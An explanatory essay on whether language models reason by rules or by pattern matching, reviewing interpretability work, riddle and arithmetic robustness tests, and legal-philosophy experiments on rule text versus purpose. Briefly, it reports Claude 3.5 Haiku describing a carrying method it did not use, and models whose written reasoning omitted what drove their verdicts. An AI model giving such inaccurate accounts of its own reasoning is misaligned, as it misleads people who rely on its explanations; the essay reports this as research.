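| Sentence | Subject | Verb | Object | Plain sum of the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cats chase dogs | (2, 1) | (4, 0) | (1, 3) | (7, 4) |
| dogs chase cats | (1, 3) | (4, 0) | (2, 1) | (7, 4) |

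In a real network the role vectors aren't this tidy and *W* mixes the columns, so no single number stands for the subject.

To find out whether a network's vectors have this form, McCoy and colleagues trained a model built on the formula to imitate them. They then replaced the network's vectors with the imitations and ran the rest of the network. A small network that reversed lists of letters still got at least 99.98% of them right. It did badly with imitations that recorded which letters were present but not their positions. The researchers also tested GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on arithmetic, logic, computer code and three ways of rewriting sentences. Its accuracy with the imitations stayed within 2.36 percentage points of normal on every task.

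The formula also predicts how to edit a sentence inside the model. Take "the clever doctor helped the lawyer". To move "clever" from the subject to the object, subtract the vector for "clever" as the subject's adjective and add the vector for "clever" as the object's adjective:

E′ = E − W(f_clever ⊗ r_subject-adjective) + W(f_clever ⊗ r_object-adjective)

The model should then continue as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". In practice the edit has to change the vectors of several tokens, because each vector carries information about earlier tokens. Edits that moved adjectives in the other direction, from object to subject, worked 98% of the time in the researchers' tests. The average success rate over 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%.

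These edits to the structure changed the answer in the predicted way. That is stronger evidence than finding information in a model's vectors, since a model may never use that information.

#### What an approximation leaves open

Fodor and Pylyshyn had foreseen that a network could appear to have structure without having it. It could have one indivisible feature for "John as the one who loves" and another for "John as the one loved", no more related to each other than either is to "has a handle". McCoy and colleagues tested for this by withholding some pairs of words and positions when they trained the imitation. For nearly all the networks, the imitation still handled the missing pairs better than chance. It couldn't have done so if the network gave every pair its own arbitrary vector.

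However, although the imitation had not seen those pairs, the network itself could have seen them in training. The result shows that the network represents familiar combinations in an orderly way, but not that it can handle unfamiliar ones. McCoy and colleagues cite work in which networks that had only seen "hedgehog" as the subject of a sentence often made errors when it was the object.

A good approximation also doesn't show exactly which structure a network uses, because an imitation that records positions from both ends of a list can reproduce a network that records them only from the left. It doesn't show how the network produces its vectors either. McCoy and colleagues compare their work to describing a finished feather without explaining how feathers grow.

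They conclude that networks are almost, but not quite, symbol systems. In one experiment, they trained a decoder to reconstruct a complex sentence from the vector that a middle layer of GPT-OSS produced for the full stop. The decoder reconstructed 71% of sentences exactly from the real vectors and 96% from the imitation vectors, even though it had never seen the imitations in training. The most likely explanation is that the imitations were a cleaner version of a structure that is somewhat noisy in the model.

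Such structure doesn't prove that a model follows principles. The look-matcher at the library door also needs to know whether the visitor is carrying the sandwich or the sandwich is on a poster of the visitor. Representing who did what to whom lets a model apply a rule about it, but the model may still answer from irrelevant details, as happened with the models whose attention heads Studdiford and Lupyan examined.

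### From memorizing sums to computing them

Researchers have seen one mechanism replace another in a network trained on arithmetic. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on about 30% of the possible pairs. It soon got those pairs right and the others mostly wrong, as we would expect if it had memorized the training pairs. Much later in training, it quite suddenly began to get nearly all the others right too.

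The researchers worked out what it had learned. It placed each number at an angle on a circle and added the angles, using the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

The network did this with several circles at once. A step of one hour turned through a different angle on each circle, and the network gave the answer that best fit all the circles together. This method was developing inside the network well before its answers on new pairs improved.

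The early and late networks gave the same answers on the training pairs but computed them differently. The difference in mechanism was also a difference in function, because they gave different answers for pairs outside the training set. The late network couldn't have found the new answers by swapping fragments that behave alike, as in Chang and colleagues' definition of coverage, because two different numbers never give the same sum when added to the same number. So it went beyond pattern matching in that sense, though it didn't use carrying or any other procedure that a schoolteacher would recognize as the rule for addition.

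Larger models seem to mix methods. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum, another recognized that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5, and together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described carrying the one, which is a correct way to add but not what it had done.

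The evidence from GPT-OSS is also mixed. McCoy and colleagues edited its vectors for −2 + 3 × −4 to turn the 3 into an 8, which should have changed the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this kind worked 97.8% of the time. But arithmetic was the only GPT-OSS task where their imitation didn't clearly beat guessing on missing number-position pairs. The problems used only whole numbers from −9 to 9, so the model might have learned each number in each position separately.

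### Would the argument against models apply to a brain?

Højer argues that language models are statistical pattern matchers and not genuine reasoners, because a model, however complex internally, is a function that maps a limited stretch of text to probabilities for the next token, and its training does not enforce logic. Even when a model writes out a chain of reasoning, Højer argues, it is only applying the same function repeatedly.

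Højer does suggest a way to measure how closely a model follows a rule of inference. If *y* follows from *x* by that rule, the model should satisfy

κ(*y* | *x*) ≥ 1 − δ

for every such pair. Given "if it is food, it is banned" and "it is food", a model with a δ of 0.05 must give "it is banned" a probability of at least 0.95. But Højer says that good results would show only that the model's probabilities are stable. So no score on this test, however good, would count as reasoning.

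A brain is also a physical system whose next state depends on its present state and its inputs, perhaps with some chance involved. If we describe those states with finite precision, we can write the brain as the same kind of function from inputs to probabilities. Neither evolution nor childhood learning enforces logic, and people accept invalid arguments about robins but reject arguments of the same form about crocodiles. If these facts rule out reasoning in a model, they rule it out in people too. A pocket calculator also fits the mathematical description, because it gives the right sum a probability of 1, so a system can be a function from inputs to probabilities and still follow a rule perfectly.

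Højer doesn't discuss brains, and could reply that reasoning means *thinking* logically, which people do and models don't. That may be right, but neither the probabilities nor the training objective establishes this claim about thought.

How a system learned is also weak evidence of what it can represent. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) answer arguments of this type, though not Højer's in particular. They point out that people learn language from sound, but nobody concludes that people can represent only patterns of sound. Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, similarly compares calling a model a pattern matcher to calling a river "just gravity acting on water", which is true but doesn't explain the river's course. These replies show that a model trained on text could contain abstract rules, but as Futrell and Mahowald acknowledge, researchers still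 have to find out whether a given model does.

Højer's case supports only a difference of degree. Two systems can have very different values of δ, and a system that draws a conclusion reliably only on familiar topics differs from one that does so on any topic.

### Rules made out of patterns

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can explain a system that processes information. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves, such as adding two numbers. The algorithmic level concerns how it solves the problem, perhaps by carrying digits or by rotating around a circle. The implementation level concerns the neurons or transistors that run the algorithm. Kelly argues that "pattern matching" describes the task models train on and gives almost no information about their algorithms.

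Following a rule at one level can consist of completing patterns at a lower one. Someone adding 47 and 38 on paper recalls that 7 and 8 make 15, writes 5, carries 1, recalls that 4 and 3 make 7, and adds the 1 to get 85. Each step completes a memorized pattern, and together the steps carry out the rule for addition, so it makes no sense to ask which of the two the person is really doing. Fodor and Pylyshyn would agree, since they think the same neurons carry out both rule-following and rule-breaking thought.

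Even if every step inside a system matches patterns, that doesn't rule out the system following a rule, because rule-following is a description of the whole system rather than of its individual steps.

Two systems can differ at the algorithmic level even if both are built from pattern matching. The early network that memorized its sums and the late one that computed them used the same kinds of multiplication and addition, so at the lowest level we could call both pattern matchers. At the algorithmic level, the early network had stored answers, while the late one had a method that worked for new pairs. We can't tell which of these a given system has just from knowing that rules can be made out of patterns.

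We also can't settle the question by picking whichever higher-level description we like, because some quus-like rule will fit any finite set of answers. A description has a better claim to be correct if it also predicts what happens when we change the system, as when the researchers moved "clever" from one noun to another. But the description needn't correspond to a single component. In an example Futrell and Mahowald borrow from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, people believe that the moon isn't made of cheese even if they have never thought about it. There may be no particular thing in their heads that is this belief, but attributing it to them can still help us predict what they will say.

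Suppose the model guarding the library door refuses the open pot of paint. An investigator could look for an internal state that represents whether an item might stain the books, then remove it. If the model now admits the paint but its verdicts on dry, harmless items stay the same, there is good reason to say that it was responding to the risk of stains. If nothing changes, the model may represent the risk but decide on some other basis, or it may have a second way of detecting the risk.

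## Testing robustness to changes that should not matter

Anyone can test a model by changing the cases it judges, whereas few people can remove a state from inside it. In a paired test, the tester makes two new versions of a case. The first has different surface features but keeps everything the rule depends on, so a system that follows the rule should give the same verdict as before. The second looks like the original but differs in something the rule depends on, so the system should change its verdict.

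Suppose the librarian has refused a sandwich in white paper. The tester now presents the same sandwich in brown paper, and then a wax sandwich in white paper. Suppose also that the list-keeper's entry reads "sandwich in white paper: refuse", and that the list-keeper admits anything that isn't on the list.

| Attendant | Sandwich in white paper | Sandwich in brown paper | Wax sandwich in white paper |
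|---|---|---|---|
| List-keeper | refuse | admit | admit |
| Look-matcher | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Purpose-tracker | refuse | refuse | admit |

If the tester changed only the paper, the look-matcher would pass, and so would an attendant who refused everything. If the tester tried only the wax sandwich, the list-keeper would pass, because he admits it just for being new. Only the purpose-tracker gets all three right. Someone who tossed a coin for each decision would get all three right one time in eight, but would get ten such sets right only about once in a billion.

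### Riddles with the trick taken out

*The Riddle Riddle*, by Bella Fascendini and colleagues at Princeton University, keeps nearly the same wording as familiar riddles but changes what is needed to answer them. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Another riddle, "What do you call a fly without wings?" (a walk), becomes "What do you call a fly with wings?" (a fly).

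The researchers made 30 such pairs. They put each question to nine models ten times, always separately, and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. They also gave 100 people six questions each, three genuine riddles and three altered ones, to answer on paper with no time limit. The models did much better on the genuine riddles, and people did much better on the altered ones. These are the averages, with four of the nine models:

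| | Correct on genuine riddles | Correct on altered riddles | Genuine riddles reproduced almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | not tested |
| All nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |

Across all questions, the models got 67.9% right and people got 65.8%, so a single score would have hidden the difference. The mistakes differed too. When models got an altered riddle wrong, they had looked for a trick 90.8% of the time, while people who got a genuine riddle wrong had taken it at face value 57.6% of the time.

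The last column comes from a check for memorization. The researchers gave each model the first 40% of an original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The more accurately a model continued a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is good evidence that memory of the original caused some of the mistakes. But a model that remembers a riddle can still solve the altered version. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the same number of riddles, yet Gemini solved 86% of the altered ones and Claude solved 35%.

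The comparison with people is uneven, because each person saw genuine and altered riddles mixed together and could notice that some were easy, while the models saw each question on its own. Somebody asked with no context how a cowboy could arrive on Sunday and leave on Monday might well suspect a trick, because people don't normally ask how something so ordinary is possible. Fascendini and colleagues consider a similar objection, that expecting a trick is rational when nearly all questions of this form have one. They reply that, whatever we call it, the models don't check whether a particular question needs a trick. That goes a little too far, because the change in content did affect the models. They looked for a trick in 82.7% of genuine riddles but only 49.7% of altered ones, though the change affected people more (63.3% and 11.6%).

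The researchers also ran all nine models without extended reasoning, a setting in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers. People could take as long as they liked. The results therefore show how these models perform when they must answer almost immediately. With extended reasoning, the same models might catch many of the mistakes.

The study also doesn't test the same trick in an unfamiliar story, which would be the other half of a paired test. A model that understood the trick should solve a new riddle about a sailor and a boat called Tuesday, while one that had only memorized the cowboy riddle should fail.

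### Rules for invented languages

Models have seen the cowboy many times, so another approach is to give them rules they have almost certainly never seen. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described made-up languages to several models without giving examples of the desired output. They were testing the "stochastic parrot" view, which in its strong form holds that shallow statistics, such as which words tend to occur together, explain everything a language model writes. They collected 50 outputs per rule from each of GPT-4o, the open models OLMo and Llama, and a Qwen model with extended reasoning on and off.

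One experiment gave models two sets of instructions containing the same pairs of letters, all rare in English. One set listed the pairs but asked for an ordinary English story. The other presented them as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. A model that merely echoed its instructions should have used the pairs about equally often in both stories. In GPT-4o's stories, the rare pairs typically made up 0.2% of all letter pairs in ordinary English and 57% in the new language. For OLMo, the figures were 0.6% and 71%, while Llama showed no reliable difference. So most of the models used the pairs differently depending on what they were asked to do with them. However, the two sets of instructions also differed in other ways, and scattering rare letter pairs through a text doesn't take much understanding.

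A translation task was more demanding. In one invented system, the endings *-qw*, *-jx* and *-kz* marked the past, present and future. In the other, *-jx* marked the past, *-kz* the present and *-qw* the future. A model that copied the endings would get every tense wrong, and the models had to combine about fifteen requirements of this sort. All the models came closer to the right answer than random strings did, which is an easy standard to meet, but some answers were exactly right.

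The researchers then made a version that used mostly numbers and punctuation, so that the correct answer shared no characters with the instructions. The median similarity to the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.65 for Qwen with extended reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo and Llama. Without extended reasoning, Qwen did no better than GPT-4o. These results suggest that most of these models could handle relations between words only when the symbols were fairly familiar. Since extended reasoning helped Qwen here, it might also change the riddle results.

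Zimmerman and colleagues admit that everything their models did counts as pattern matching if patterns can be as abstract as we like, but they deny that the patterns are superficial. Their best results support this, because no common sequence of English words would lead a model to swap the tense endings correctly.

### True in principle or merely frequent

A learner can also go wrong by relying on something that usually accompanies what matters. Most of the sandwiches the librarian refused may have come in paper, but the paper wasn't the reason. To find out whether a learner knows this, a tester has to distinguish how often paper accompanies a refused sandwich from whether it is a reason to refuse one.

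Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2024), in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, tested this with 208 general statements. People agree that airplanes have wings and passengers, but having wings is part of being an airplane, while having passengers is just common. On a scale from −3 (completely false) to +3 (completely true), the 84 participants rated the wings statement 2.9 on average. Adding *because they are airplanes* lowered the average only to 2.6. The same addition lowered the average for the passengers statement from 1.8 to 0.6. People's ratings still separated the two kinds of property after the researchers controlled for how common each property was.

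The grammar of these sentences doesn't mark the difference, so some psychologists had argued that nobody could learn it by association. The researchers first tested six small language models, including BERT and GPT-2, by measuring the similarity between each model's vectors for the thing and for the property. The vectors for "airplanes" were closer to those for "have wings" than to those for "have passengers", but this gap largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for frequency. They then asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for ratings directly. GPT-3.5's ratings barely distinguished the two kinds of property, while GPT-4's clearly did.

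The researchers measured the small models differently, so part of the gap between them and GPT-4 may come from the method. The comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 doesn't have this problem. Since GPT-4 came out in 2023, at least one model trained mainly on text has been able to tell what belongs to a thing from what merely tends to go with it, though it may not always use this distinction when it answers other questions.

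### Altered arithmetic and longer puzzles

Much of the current argument about pattern matching goes back to two studies by Apple researchers. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made 50 versions of each of 100 school word problems from a well-known test, changing the names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions. When they added an irrelevant remark, such as that some of the fruit was smaller than average, accuracy fell by up to 65%. They concluded that the models were probably imitating steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

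Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test with new names and numbers on 20 of the smaller models. The change in accuracy was statistically significant for only eight of them. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder, and the effect disappeared in four of the eight models after the researchers adjusted for this. One model, phi-2, no longer did worse on the new versions when it could write a short program and leave the calculation to a computer. The researchers found memorized patterns to be the best explanation for only two models. But the test used just 100 original problems, so a real drop could easily fail to reach significance, and the other twelve models may have had one too.

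The irrelevant remarks had produced the biggest drops. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a new version of that test with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Opus wrote 945 usable remarks, and across all of them accuracy fell about as much as in 2024. But many of the remarks weren't clearly irrelevant. In one, officials had reviewed three of a player's three-point baskets and found that they were worth two points each. GPT-5.5 classed only 117 of the 945 as truly irrelevant, and on those the drop was between zero and two percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance.

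This suggests that the models had mostly been making reasonable guesses about what the questioner wanted. However, GPT-5.5 chose which remarks to keep, and if a remark tends to mislead language models, it may well have classified that remark as ambiguous and removed the kind of case the test was for. Claude Opus kept 36% of the remarks when it did the sorting, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5, and the two models often disagreed about which ones were irrelevant. The drop was indistinguishable from zero with either selection.

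Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, varied the size of a problem while keeping its rules the same. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Models built for extended reasoning solved small puzzles but failed completely beyond a certain size, much as other models had failed on sums longer than their training examples. Near that size they also began to reason less, although they were well below their output limit.

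Critics soon found problems with the puzzles. In one, pairs of people have to cross a river in a boat that holds three, which is impossible with six or more pairs, as Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. When they used only solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that models were very accurate on the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks when they could write a program instead of listing all 32,767 moves. Textbooks often include that program, so a model might have memorized it. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also asked for only a few moves at a time, and Gemini still struggled from about eight disks, so the length of the list wasn't the whole problem.

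Later models did not make the drop go away. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% past a certain size. They expected real reasoning to get worse gradually and pattern matching to fail abruptly, so they took these drops as a sign of brittle shortcuts. But their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi gives a reason to doubt this. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, its chance of solving the whole puzzle is about

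P = p^(2ⁿ − 1)

With *p* = 0.99, the chance of getting every move right is 73% for five disks, 28% for seven, 8% for eight and 0.6% for nine. Someone who knew the rule perfectly but slipped on one move in a hundred would therefore also appear to collapse on longer puzzles. Repeating the same illegal move, even in short puzzles, would be better evidence of a missing rule.

By late 2026, AI systems were also solving problems that nobody had solved before, in some cases with proofs that a computer had checked. An older and simpler example is FunSearch, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023. It worked on the cap set problem, which is to choose as many points as possible in a certain kind of grid without any three lying on a line. A language model wrote short programs for choosing points, another program scored the results, and the best programs went back to the model as a starting point for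 new ones. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, while the largest previously known had 496. The model can't have copied that set from its training text. So the claim that models merely match patterns is false if it means that they can only reproduce solutions they have seen. But the system tried a very large number of programs and kept the few that scored well, so its success doesn't show that the model grasped why they worked. Likewise, a computer-checked proof shows that a result is correct, but not how the system found it. We can't infer from either kind of success whether a riddle without a trick would mislead the same system.

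### Who decides which changes are irrelevant?

A paired test depends on the tester's judgement about which changes matter, and that depends on the rule. The colour of the wrapping paper is irrelevant if the rule is "no food in the library", but it would matter if the library had agreed to allow the white-wrapped sandwiches from a charity sale. So the tester has to assume a rule to test whether the system follows one, and a system that follows a different rule may look as if it follows none. The remark about the baskets shows that this happens in practice. A model that adjusts the score is wrong according to the answer key, but it may be applying a good rule about corrected scores.

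This objection shows that no paired test can detect rule-following in general, but a test can still show whether a system treats cases the way one particular rule requires. This isn't circular if the tester states the rule in advance, just as a teacher who needs an answer key to mark sums isn't assuming that the pupil can add.

If the system fails, the tester can look for another rule that would explain its answers and test that one. Suppose a model is counting apricots and leaves out four that the question describes as unusually small. It may be using every number in the question, or it may be treating small apricots as not good enough to count. The tester could mention four birds in the tree instead. If the model subtracts the birds as well, it's probably using every number. If it ignores them, it was more likely excluding the apricots because of their size, and the tester can check this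 by stating that small ones count too.

The tester can also judge the system by what it says matters. Suppose an attendant says that the colour of the paper makes no difference, then admits only the sandwich in brown paper. The attendant has broken a rule they accepted, regardless of what the tester had in mind. The same check works on a model that can state the library rule.

People sometimes fail these tests too. The Princeton participants got about one in five altered riddles wrong, and changing coffee to stew reversed most people's answers to the question about the stove. Children have to learn the skill. Fascendini and colleagues cite work in which children aged three to seven only gradually learned to tell questions that need an inventive answer from those that don't.

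A single failure doesn't prove that someone is merely matching patterns, because people who follow principles also fail sometimes. Robustness is a matter of degree, and it can differ from one kind of change to another. An attendant who is fooled by one wax apple in fifty is much closer to following the rule than one who is fooled by all of them, but either might still do badly with sandwiches behind glass.

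## Testing sensitivity to what a rule is for

With the sandwich behind glass, the attendant has to choose between the text of the library's rule and its purpose. Legal philosophers have argued about such cases since 1958, usually through the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park.

### Vehicles in the park

The philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule against taking vehicles into a public park. The rule clearly bans ordinary cars, but whether it bans bicycles, roller skates and toy cars is open to argument. Hart concluded that general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases. He thought a judge could apply the rule to core cases just by knowing what the words mean, and had to consider what the rule ought to cover only in the penumbra.

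In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), Lon Fuller rejected this account even for the core. Suppose some local patriots want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park. It is a vehicle, but it won't run anyone over. Fuller thought ordinary cars seem like easy cases only because every likely purpose of the rule excludes them. Whether the rule is meant to keep the park quiet or people safe, we know "without thinking" that a noisy car must stay out.

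Fuller's other example was a five-dollar fine for sleeping in a railway station. The police arrest two men. One is a passenger who fell asleep sitting upright at three in the morning while waiting for a late train. The other has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but hasn't fallen asleep yet. The rule's wording covers only the passenger, although its purpose was to prevent what the second man did. Fuller asked whether a judge who fined the second man and freed the first would be unfaithful to the law.

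Frederick Schauer, another legal philosopher, prefers this example in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008), because a truck on a pedestal is arguably no longer a vehicle, while a snoring passenger is certainly asleep. Schauer also thinks the truck counts against Fuller's theory of meaning, since it is a puzzle only because "vehicle" means something apart from the rule's purpose. If the patriots had wanted to plant poppies instead, nobody would have thought of the rule. So Fuller's cases show that text and purpose can conflict, but not what a judge should do about it. Hart later conceded that a legal system could settle its core cases by purpose, though not that every system must.

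### Why a rule binds when its purpose doesn't

Schauer's *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991) explains the drawbacks of having judges go by a rule's purpose, which may seem the obviously sensible approach. Suppose a country sets the driving age at sixteen to keep irresponsible drivers off the road. The rule is over-inclusive because it stops some fifteen-year-olds who would drive carefully, and under-inclusive because it allows some seventeen-year-olds who drive recklessly.

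An official who corrects both mistakes is treating the rule as a rule of thumb, and makes the same decisions as if there were only the purpose to go by. On Schauer's account, a rule exists only to the extent that people treat it as a reason for deciding even when its purpose favours a different decision. A police officer ordered to ticket everyone driving above 55 miles per hour is working under a rule, whereas one ordered to "ensure safe driving" has much more room for judgement.

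Schauer's main reason for wanting a rule that sometimes gives the wrong answer is that it limits the power of officials. If judges, bureaucrats and police officers may set a rule aside whenever they think the result is bad, they will sometimes be mistaken, and a society may prefer some bad results to giving them that authority.

So the purpose-tracker at the library isn't following a rule in Schauer's sense, though it is following a principle. Schauer also describes a position in between, "rule-sensitive particularism", where the official decides each case on its merits but counts the value of having a rule among those merits. Such an official might admit the sealed sandwich on a quiet afternoon but refuse it when twenty visitors are watching, each with a lunch box.

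### Crossing text with purpose

Experimenters have turned these arguments into a test with four kinds of case. For example, a restaurant owner puts up a "No Dogs Permitted" sign to stop pets from disturbing customers.

| | The visit defeats the purpose | The visit doesn't defeat the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks the text | a man brings his unruly dog | a blind man brings his well-trained guide dog |
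| It doesn't break the text | a man brings his naughty pet monkey | colleagues meet over dinner |

Participants say how strongly they agree that the person broke the rule, on a scale from 1 to 7. Someone who goes only by the text objects to both dogs, and someone who goes only by the purpose objects to the unruly dog and the monkey. Most people fall somewhere in between. If *A* and *B* are the average ratings in the top row, from left to right, and *C* and *D* are those in the bottom row, then

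weight on text = (*A* + *B* − *C* − *D*) / 2

weight on purpose = (*A* + *C* − *B* − *D*) / 2

For example, ratings of 7, 5, 3 and 1 give a weight of 4 on the text and 2 on the purpose.

Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, found that people use both a rule's text and its purpose to judge whether someone has violated it. Across four rules, participants had a 62% chance of seeing a violation when someone broke only the text and a 22% chance when someone defeated only the purpose. People with legal training showed the same pattern.

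The balance between text and purpose depended on what else the researchers asked. In another of their experiments, participants who weren't asked about blame gave almost equal ratings to breaking only the text and breaking only the purpose, at about 3.5 out of 7. When the researchers also asked whether the person was morally blameworthy, the rating for breaking only the text rose to 4.6, while the rating for breaking only the purpose hardly changed. Struchiner and colleagues suggest that once people can express blame separately, they take the question about the rule to be about something other than blame. There is therefore no single human balance for a model to match.

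In the first experiment, 48% of participants said that a guide dog broke the rule, while 90% said the same of a quiet dog that looked like a teddy bear and that its owner carried in a purse. Participants thought the two dogs about equally unlikely to bother anyone, so the rule's stated purpose can't explain the difference. People may have remembered that restaurants usually have to admit guide dogs, or disliked the owner smuggling in the other dog. A model that treats the guide dog leniently could be relying on that same fact about guide dogs.

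### Testing models with new dogs

Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, used this design to test whether models had learned to apply rules or had just memorized the published experiments. They ran five experiments with 13 models. For the first, they wrote a new version of every case in an older study about dogs in a restaurant, vehicles in a park, shoes in a home and the shooting of wild animals. For example, they replaced the guide dog with a service dog and the monkey with a squawking parrot. They finished collecting answers in January 2025, and none of the four models in this experiment had training data from after May 2024, so the training data couldn't have included the new cases.

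One study compared 115 people with GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2 90B, running each model 240 times. The rule's text and its purpose both affected the judgements of the people and every model, in both the old and new cases.

Nunes and colleagues had predicted no difference between the old and new cases, but people put slightly less weight on the text in the new ones (2.78, compared with 3.08). All four models shifted in the same direction, with weights ranging from 3.08 to 4.2 for the old cases and from 2.62 to 3.54 for the new ones. The researchers take this as evidence that the models picked up a subtle difference between the two sets that the researchers themselves had missed.

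The result is interesting, but four matches out of four is less striking than it may sound, because models train on similar text and tend to resemble each other. If one moved in the same direction as people by luck, the others probably would too. The change in people was also small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The models also gave noticeably more weight to a rule's purpose, while the researchers report no such rise in people.

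A second experiment used four newer and cheaper models: GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3. The researchers varied the wording of the instructions and sometimes reversed the scale so that 1 meant "strongly agree". These changes affected the answers somewhat, but the rule's text and purpose mattered in every variation. The models' average ratings had a typical correlation of 0.91 with people's.

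Ratings that ignore a rule's purpose can still produce a correlation that high. In the example above, a strict literalist would give 7 to both dogs and 1 to everything else, and those ratings have a correlation of 0.89 with the ratings of 7, 5, 3 and 1. The separate effect of purpose is much better evidence of sensitivity to what the rule is for, because a literalist wouldn't show it.

This rules out the list-keeper's kind of pattern matching, since the new cases weren't on any list. But a service dog is very like a guide dog, so a model that remembered the published case could apply its verdict to the new one. However, the models' answers correlated better with people's on the new cases than on the old ones, which is the opposite of what we'd expect if the models were mostly repeating published results.

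### Hurrying a model

The next two experiments used a difference between people and machines. In a 2023 study, Brian Flanagan and colleagues made some people answer within four seconds and others wait fifteen seconds before answering. The hurried group put more weight on the rule's purpose and less on its text than the delayed group did. One explanation is that the delay gives people time to suppress an immediate moral reaction.

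A model that answers with a single token does the same amount of computation whatever the prompt contains. A reminder that "you will only have 4 seconds to answer" therefore takes nothing away from it. Nunes and colleagues reasoned that a model reciting the published results would imitate hurried people, while a model that had mastered the concept would ignore the reminder. They got a mixture:

| | Effect of being told to hurry, compared with being told to wait |
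|---|---|
| People (really hurried) | less weight on text, more on purpose |
| GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B | no detectable change |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | saw a violation in 54% of text-only cases, down from 70% |
| Claude 3 Opus | saw fewer violations in both text-only and purpose-only cases |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash | same direction as people |
| GPT-5 Mini, Qwen 3 | less weight on purpose, the opposite of people |

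The effects in the four newer models also appeared under some wordings of the instructions but not others, whereas the basic effects of text and purpose appeared regardless of wording.

Nunes and colleagues conclude from this that competence may involve "principled divergence" from people. If people answer differently only because they lack time, a system with enough time should not copy them. By this standard, GPT-4o and Llama did better than the two models that behaved most like people.

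This seems right, but it makes the evidence harder to use. If agreement with people counts as competence in one experiment and disagreement counts as competence in the next, we need a way to tell, before seeing the results, which human habits are limitations. Here the researchers assume that the slower, more literal answer is the competent one. Fuller might have said that the hurried group had understood the rule and the others had reasoned their way to a worse reading of it. A model could also react to the reminder because the instructions in the second of these experiments told it to act as a participant in a study, and someone playing a hurried participant well would answer as a hurried participant does.

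The fifth experiment varied how much computation the models actually did by setting reasoning effort to low, medium or high in GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS 120B. Effort made no detectable difference in the first three. GPT-OSS classified more cases as violations at low effort. Claude Sonnet 5 put less weight on the text as effort rose, whereas a delay makes people more literal. Both text and purpose affected judgments in all five models at every setting.

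Nunes and colleagues conclude that models, like fluent speakers, mostly apply rules without working through a chain of steps. With only 60 runs at each setting, though, the experiment could have missed small changes. In a small sample of the models' written reasoning, the researchers also found that the models usually discussed the rule's text, even when only its purpose was at stake. The purpose did influence the verdicts, but the models seldom wrote that down.

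### One cent over the limit

So far the models seem to interpret rules reasonably. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2026) reached a much less flattering conclusion by asking models what they would do. One of its ten scenarios asks whether the model would buy flour for a friend's birthday cake when the friend has said not to pay more than $10 and the cheapest flour costs $10.01.

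Of the people who got this version, 92.3% said yes. The researchers surveyed 303 people in the United States. Each person saw every scenario once, with one of six levels of exception chosen at random. For the flour, the levels ran from $10.01 to $25. People became stricter as the exception grew. In another scenario, a pizza shop delivers only within 10 miles. When a customer lived a hundredth of a mile too far away, 59.6% of participants would deliver, but when the customer lived 15 miles too far away, 90.6% refused.

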